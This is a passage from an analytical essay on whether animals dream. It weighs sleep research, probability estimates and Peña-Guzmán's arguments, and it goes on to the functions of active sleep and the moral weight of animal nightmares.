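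Doubts about what the similarity covers lower the estimate only modestly. Suppose there is an even chance that the animal's active sleep shares whatever makes REM sleep rich in dreams, and that otherwise it brings dreams only as often as quiet sleep does. A conscious sleeper would then dream 67.5% of the time in active sleep, and the overall chance would fall from 0.24 to about 0.2.

If a conscious animal had ten separate stretches of quiet sleep in a night, each with a 55% chance of a dream, the chance that it would not dream at all would be 0.45¹⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. Whether the species ever dreams would then depend almost entirely on whether it is conscious.

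That calculation assumes any conscious animal can have experiences while asleep, which may be false. Solms's patients were conscious when awake but said they no longer dreamed. If only half of conscious species could dream, the figures of 0.24 and 0.165 would fall to 0.12 and about 0.08.

Some researchers would refuse to estimate the probability that an animal is conscious. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, defends agnosticism, arguing that nobody can observe another animal's consciousness directly and that there are strong reasons to doubt that science can infer it. Anyone who accepts this has to be agnostic about animal dreams too, however good sleep recordings become. Most people are more confident that a dog is conscious than that a fruit fly is, which is why a dog's twitching paw seems much better evidence of dreaming than a fly's twitching leg.

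### Dreams outside REM sleep cut both ways

Because people also dream in NREM sleep, an animal does not need active sleep to dream. A dolphin with no clear REM sleep might still dream, as Manger and Siegel accept in their softer stance, and so might an animal with only quiet sleep. In the example above, a species with no active sleep would still have a 0.165 chance of dreaming at any moment.

Because people also dream outside REM sleep, active sleep is less informative when an animal does have it. If people dreamed only in REM sleep, finding REM sleep in a conscious animal would be a major discovery about its inner life. Instead, it raises the estimated chance that the animal is dreaming at that moment from 55% to 80%.

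Dement and Kleitman's strict counts, which fit the narrow sense of "dream", were 80% for REM sleep and 7% for NREM sleep. With a 0.3 chance of experience, the probability of a dream would be 0.24 in active sleep and 0.021 in NREM sleep, a more than tenfold difference. Their NREM figure is probably too low, though story-like dreams are more concentrated in REM sleep. But a story-like dream also requires more of the animal, which has to construct a scene and place itself within it. Animals are therefore least likely to dream in the sense for which active sleep is most informative.

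### Peña-Guzmán's case for animal dreams

The belief that animals dream is much older than sleep research. Everitt quotes Charles Darwin, who wrote in 1871 that dogs, cats, horses and probably all the higher animals have vivid dreams. Behaviourist psychologists later discouraged talk of animal dreams because nobody could observe a dream. The philosopher David Peña-Guzmán tried to revive the idea in *When Animals Dream* (2022). In an interview for the University of Chicago's *Do animals dream*, he said that virtually none of the twentieth-century publications on animal sleep mention dreams. This is a slight exaggeration. Most researchers did avoid the word, but Jouvet named his cats' behaviour after dreams, and Vaughan's 1964 abstract on monkeys had "dreaming" in its title.

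Peña-Guzmán groups his evidence under brain activity, behaviour and anatomy. For brain activity, he relies on Dave and Margoliash's 2000 recordings of sleeping zebra finches, whose neurons fired as they did during singing. He infers that the birds were dreaming of their song. Dave and Margoliash were more cautious. According to *Dreaming A Better World for Animals* (King, 2024), an admiring review of Peña-Guzmán's book, they compared the birds to laptops, which are unaware of the programs they run.

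Peña-Guzmán replies that the finches' throats moved as well, so the song was more than a pattern in the brain. But the throat muscles follow signals from the brain, so their movement is another effect of the same activity, not separate evidence of experience. The activity during sleep also matches singing less closely than he suggests. King quotes him describing the sleeping pattern as an "exact structural replica" of the waking one, but most of the song-like muscle activity that Mindlin's group later recorded was fragmentary.

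Peña-Guzmán's most striking behavioural case comes from chimpanzees that had learned American Sign Language. In the 1990s a primatologist put cameras in their sleeping quarters and filmed several signing in their sleep. One signed for coffee, which the chimpanzees had been given and learned to ask for. He takes this to mean that animals dream about things they have learned in their own lives, as well as about predators and prey.

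A sign for coffee is much better evidence than a twitch, because random movements would hardly ever produce it. But Everitt's comparison still applies, since an awake pianist who drums his fingers may not be thinking about the piano. The signs were also well practised, so they may have been a habit repeated in sleep, like the monkey's bar press. The signing does show that learned behaviour can surface during a chimpanzee's sleep. Since few people doubt that chimpanzees are conscious, it is reasonable to think that a dream sometimes accompanies the signing.

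Michael, a captive gorilla, may have described his dreams. His keepers interpreted some of his signs as a report of poachers killing gorillas, apparently the subject of his nightmares. Peña-Guzmán accepts published accounts of this, but King, who is otherwise persuaded by Peña-Guzmán's book, points out that journalists have seriously questioned how the keepers interpreted the signs. A reliable dream report would be a kind of evidence that no other animal has provided, so the case needs stronger support than the keepers' interpretation.

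Peña-Guzmán also argues that dreams reveal imagination. In a 2015 experiment by Ólafsdóttir and colleagues, rats saw food in an arm of a maze that they could not enter, then slept. When the researchers later let them into the arm, the rats' place cells fired in sequences that had already appeared during the nap. Peña-Guzmán describes the sleeping rats as imagining a future in which they got what they wanted. The experiment is good evidence that a rat's brain can prepare a route the rat has seen but not yet walked, but as with other replay, it does not show that the rat experienced the journey while asleep.

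He told Popular Science's *Do dogs dream* that there will never be a "silver bullet" and that no single piece of evidence will settle the question. This is compatible with Ungurean's remark that none of the reasons is sufficient by itself, since weak reasons can add up to a strong one. How strong depends on whether they are independent. Suppose the starting chance that an animal dreams is 20%, and researchers find three signs, each three times as likely in a dreaming animal as in a dreamless one. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 27 and raise the chance to 87%. If all three are effects of one cause that needs no experience, such as a general activation of the brain, they multiply the odds by only three, and the chance is 43%. Brain activity, twitches and replay are probably somewhere in between, since they often share a source.

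In *Do animals dream?*, Malinowski, Scheel and McCloskey (2021) are more cautious. They start from what accompanies dreaming in people and consider three measures that do not require a verbal report: patterns of brain activity, replay of recent memories, and movements that act out a dream. The first two suit mammals and birds, because researchers can record their brain activity. Acting out suits octopuses, because their skin shows what their brains are doing.

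This gives researchers something to look for, but none of the three measures has yet proved a reliable sign of dreaming in people, and no measure can be more reliable in an octopus than in a person.

### Is the argument circular?

Peña-Guzmán also argues that an animal must be conscious to dream. He told the University of Chicago's podcast that a dream is by definition a world that appears to an ego at its centre. He calls this kind of consciousness subjective. He adds affective consciousness, because he thinks all dreams are emotional to some degree, and metacognition, the ability to think about one's own thinking.

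One objection is that the argument is circular. If a dream is by definition a conscious experience, then nobody can show that an octopus dreams without first showing that it is conscious, so dreaming could not serve as evidence of consciousness.

Inferring consciousness from dreaming need not be circular, even though dreams are by definition conscious experiences. A detective may infer from a forced window that a burglar broke in, and so conclude that a person was in the house. A burglar is by definition a person, but the detective can describe the window without mentioning anybody. Similarly, a researcher can describe neurons that fire in the order they fired during singing, or a cat that stalks when no prey is there, without assuming any experience. If dreaming is the best explanation of those facts, the researcher can conclude that the animal is conscious.

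The reply removes the circularity but leaves the argument weak. The forced window would be little evidence of a burglar if storms broke windows in the same way. In animal sleep, the competing explanation is that the brain does the same processing without any experience, which predicts the same firing, twitches and skin patterns as dreaming does. Dreaming usually seems the better explanation of a sleeping cat's behaviour because we already think cats are conscious, and that belief comes from their waking lives.

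Dreams could show something new even about an animal whose consciousness is not in doubt. A dreaming monkey would be experiencing things that are not there, which is a form of imagination. In *Animal Dreaming Should Give Us Ethical Pause*, Peña-Guzmán makes this point against the view that other animals are trapped in the here and now. It is probably his best use of the evidence, because it does not depend on sleep showing whether the animal is conscious.

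Peña-Guzmán makes a further claim based on metacognition, though he calls this the most speculative part of the book. Rhesus monkeys can learn a task in which they press one of two buttons for a full reward or a third, meaning "don't know", for a smaller one. They tend to choose the third when the task gets hard. He suggests that animals able to monitor their own certainty, such as great apes and some birds, might have lucid dreams. But most people can judge their own certainty well and still rarely notice that they are dreaming, so the monkeys' skill is weak evidence that any of them ever notice it.

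### Does dreaming need a self or an imagination?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015, revised January 2026) describes simulation theories, which use "dream" in roughly the narrow sense and, like Peña-Guzmán, make a self central to dreaming. Under these theories, an isolated image or bodily sensation during sleep would be an experience but not a dream.

The self in question may be minimal. The philosopher Jennifer Windt argues that in some dreams people feel located at a particular place and time without any sense of having a body. An animal might feel located in this way too. A mouse's head-direction cells represent which way it is virtually facing in REM sleep, and a rat's place cells represent positions on a track. Representing a location is probably necessary for the kind of selfhood Windt describes, but it is not the same as feeling located there, since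 a robot vacuum cleaner also keeps a map with its own position marked on it.

Other philosophers argue that dreams are imaginings, not hallucinations. If dreaming required the ability to call up images at will, most animals might be ruled out. But many people with aphantasia, who cannot deliberately picture things, still dream, which is evidence against that requirement. Domhoff's view is easier to extend to animals because it treats dreaming as spontaneous imaginative thought. However, it attributes dreaming to a network that researchers have identified in the human brain, and some species will lack anything comparable.

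The psychologist Foulkes, who studied children's dreams, takes the strictest position. *Dreaming, reflective consciousness, and feelings in the preschool child* (Foulkes, 2017) adopts the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's distinction between two senses of consciousness. A creature is conscious in one sense if it is awake, alert and processing what is around it, and in a stronger sense if it can reflect on events and imagine new situations. LeDoux found no nonhuman animal that met his criteria for the stronger sense, and Foulkes argues that children probably do not meet them until about age five.

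Foulkes's position fits his finding that young children report few dreams. But on LeDoux's criteria, a creature without the stronger kind of consciousness has no conscious emotional feelings, so Foulkes's position would imply that a four-year-old who screams at a dog does not feel afraid. Many people will find that hard to accept. Reflection is also a strange thing to require of a dreamer, since people in ordinary dreams seldom reflect enough to notice when a scene makes no sense. The requirement to imagine new situations is more reasonable, but it applies to dreams in the narrow sense. A baby or a rat could feel a flash of fear or see a patch of light in its sleep without meeting it.

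At the other extreme, some definitions leave experience out. The sleep researcher Philippe Mourrain told Handwerk that dreaming is best explained as a shuffling of synapses that resets neural connections for the next day. Fish and flies could easily dream in that sense without having experiences, so finding this kind of dreaming in them would not answer the question most people are asking.

### What active sleep may be for

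Many researchers think active sleep must do something useful, because twitching or changing colour while hard to rouse looks dangerous for an animal. If its function is something other than dreaming, dreams might not be needed to explain it, but that depends on what each proposed function would explain.

| Proposed function | What it would help to explain | What the brain would have to represent |
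|---|---|---|
| Warming the brain | Wake-like activity | Nothing |
| Tuning movement | Twitches and the signals that return from the limbs | The animal's own body |
| Strengthening memories | Replay of a track or a task | Past events |
| Regulating emotion | More REM sleep after frightening events | Events and whether they were good or bad |
| Tuning prediction | Mixed and varied patterns of activity | Events that might happen |

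Brain warming is the explanation least related to dreaming, because any vigorous brain activity would produce heat, whatever the brain was processing. It may help explain REM sleep in mammals, whose brains cool during NREM sleep. It is harder to apply to flies and octopuses, whose temperature follows their surroundings, and it does not explain why a sleeping octopus repeats its waking skin patterns.

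Work on newborn rats shows that the need to tune movement explains an infant's twitches well, and the same explanation may apply to octopuses. According to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Snoozing Cephalopods May Wear Their Dreams on Their Skin*, not all animals have the high-level memory functions of re-experiencing events and dreaming, so the octopus's skin patterns could reflect simpler motor learning instead.

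The evidence on emotion comes mostly from people and rodents. Van De Poll and van Swinderen describe an experiment in which volunteers learned to fear simple shapes paired with mild electric shocks, then saw the shapes without shocks until the fear faded. Those deprived of REM sleep that night became afraid again more readily than those who lost a similar amount of NREM sleep. Mice can have extra REM sleep after fear training.

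Van De Poll and van Swinderen think that emotion is a special case of a more general process, in which the brain constantly predicts what will happen next and uses surprise to correct its predictions. Too much surprise means the brain has failed to learn the regularities of its world, but without any surprise it stops learning. They propose that active sleep keeps surprise between these extremes. While the animal is cut off from the outside world, its brain can run through many possible events and weaken habits that fit the recent past too closely, so the animal can still notice what is new when it wakes.

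They support this with several findings. People who learned to predict the "weather" from abstract cues did better after a nap, and their improvement was related to how much REM sleep they had. REM sleep takes up far more of a newborn's day than of an old person's, which would make sense if newborns have the most to learn about predicting the world. Flies that had lost sleep regained their attention to new objects after researchers used light to make them sleep.

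None of this tests the proposal directly. A correlation with REM sleep in a nap study does not show that REM sleep improved the predictions, and other kinds of learning could also explain why newborns have so much REM sleep. A better test would be to deprive flies of active sleep without disturbing their quiet sleep, and check whether they stop preferring new objects. Researchers would first have to agree on how to tell when a fly is in active sleep.

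The theory is useful here because, as Van De Poll and van Swinderen say, it avoids any need to explain dreaming. They question whether it matters what a fly or an unborn child might dream about, and they warn against using active sleep as a simple indicator of which animals are conscious. They later bring dreaming back in, writing that "We need to dream to keep from becoming habit-driven, entropy-minimizing robots." But their theory does not require dreaming, since a computer can run simulations to improve its predictions without experiencing them.

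All of these functions are compatible with dreaming, just as a heart can pump blood and also make a sound. The philosopher Owen Flanagan suggests that human dreams may be a by-product like that sound, accompanying useful activity in the sleeping brain without having a function themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that dreams occur in every stage of sleep, so a theory of what dreams are for has to be separate from a theory of what REM sleep is for.

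The functions do compete with dreaming as explanations of particular signs. If one of them can explain a puppy's kicks or an octopus's colour changes, an observer needs some other reason to think that the animal is dreaming.

Some researchers have proposed functions for dreaming itself. According to threat simulation theory, people dream of dangers because rehearsing them helped their ancestors survive. The theory could be extended to animals that live with predators, but it has trouble explaining how dreams help when people forget most of them, and a rehearsal might work just as well without being consciously experienced.

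### Is active sleep evidence of sentience?

An animal is sentient if it can feel, in particular if some of its experiences are pleasant or unpleasant. If active sleep were itself good evidence of sentience, the upper limit on the probability that an animal dreams would rise, so the strength of that evidence matters.

How strongly active sleep supports sentience depends on how often species without experience would have it too. Suppose again that the chance of sentience starts at 0.3, and that 90% of sentient species have active sleep. If 90% of species without experience also have it, finding it leaves the chance at 0.3. If 60% of them have it, the chance rises to about 0.39. If only 10% have it, the chance rises to about 0.79.

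Nobody knows how common active sleep is among animals that have brains but no experiences, because there is no agreed list of such animals. There are reasons to suspect that it is common. Young animals keep twitching after surgeons have disconnected the forebrain, and a fly's brain can stay highly active under a general anaesthetic. Warming the brain, tuning movement and improving predictions would all be useful to an animal whether or not it felt anything. If the benefits of active sleep don't depend on experience, there is no reason to expect it to have evolved only in sentient animals.

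Someone who thinks flexible prediction requires consciousness could disagree. On that view, an animal that needs active sleep to balance prediction and surprise would probably be conscious, so active sleep would be a useful clue. But the evidence for consciousness would then be the animal's ability to learn and to notice what is new, which researchers can study much more directly while it is awake. How the animal weighs a reward against an injury would also be more informative than how its legs move while it sleeps.

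### What good and bad dreams would add

Peña-Guzmán thinks that if animals dream, they have moral status, meaning that we have obligations to them for their own sake. He argues that dreams are phenomenal states, because there is something it feels like to have them, and that phenomenal consciousness is what gives a creature moral status.

Everitt accepts that dreams would be phenomenal states but objects that the argument depends entirely on the claim about moral status, which is not justified. He prefers Jeremy Bentham's question of whether a creature can suffer. He thinks we owe nothing to an organism that cannot feel pain or distress, even if it has vivid dreams.

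An animal that has nightmares passes Everitt's test, because nightmares are distressing. Everitt and Peña-Guzmán disagree only about a creature whose dreams and waking life are completely neutral. It is hard to say what would count as harming such a creature, so Everitt seems to have the stronger argument here. Peña-Guzmán needs his claim that dreams are always emotional to reach a conclusion about how we should treat animals.

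If an animal is sentient, its dreams would matter because they would affect how its life goes. House cats spend at least three hours a day in REM sleep. If they dream for 80% of that time, they have more than two additional hours of experience a day, which could be good or bad. The octopus species that Pophale's group studied has about ten 75-second bouts of active sleep a day, or about twelve and a half minutes in total. Experiences in quiet sleep could add much more in both animals, though they may be fainter.

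Bad dreams might also prolong the harm of a waking experience. Field workers have described young elephants that seem to have nightmares after watching poachers kill a member of their family. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues that King describes, one group of rats received electric shocks to their feet while a second group had to watch. Three weeks later the rats froze when the researchers returned them to the same place, and afterwards they woke in a panic.

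Peña-Guzmán treats these awakenings as nightmares. They may be, but, as with Costello the octopus, a startled awakening does not show that the animal was dreaming. A sentient rat that wakes in a panic is frightened whether or not a dream caused the panic, so the question matters less for the rats' welfare than it seems. If the rats also had nightmares, the experiment did more harm than their waking behaviour alone would suggest, and a committee that approves such studies would have reason to count the additional harm.

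Symons's vigilance hypothesis, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, gives one reason to expect more fear than pain in dreams. He argued that dreamed sounds, smells and pains would distract a sleeper from real dangers, so natural selection should have made them rare, while dreamed sights and movements are harmless to an animal that lies still with its eyes shut. If this holds for other mammals, dogs' dreams may contain few smells.

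The best way to prevent bad dreams in animals is probably to improve their waking lives. Animals that live without chronic fear, pain or confinement would have less to be frightened of in their sleep, and there are strong reasons to give sentient animals such a life anyway. King writes that our treatment of animals must not depend entirely on whether they can dream. She thinks that some animals probably don't, and that almost all of them still deserve protection and kindness.

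The same upper limit applies to this moral argument. An octopus is no more likely to have nightmares than to be able to feel anything. So if the possibility of nightmares is a reason to treat octopuses more gently, the possibility that they can feel when awake is at least as strong a reason. That reason already applied when researchers cut the tips off nine octopuses' arms, under anaesthetic, to study what their brains do during active sleep.
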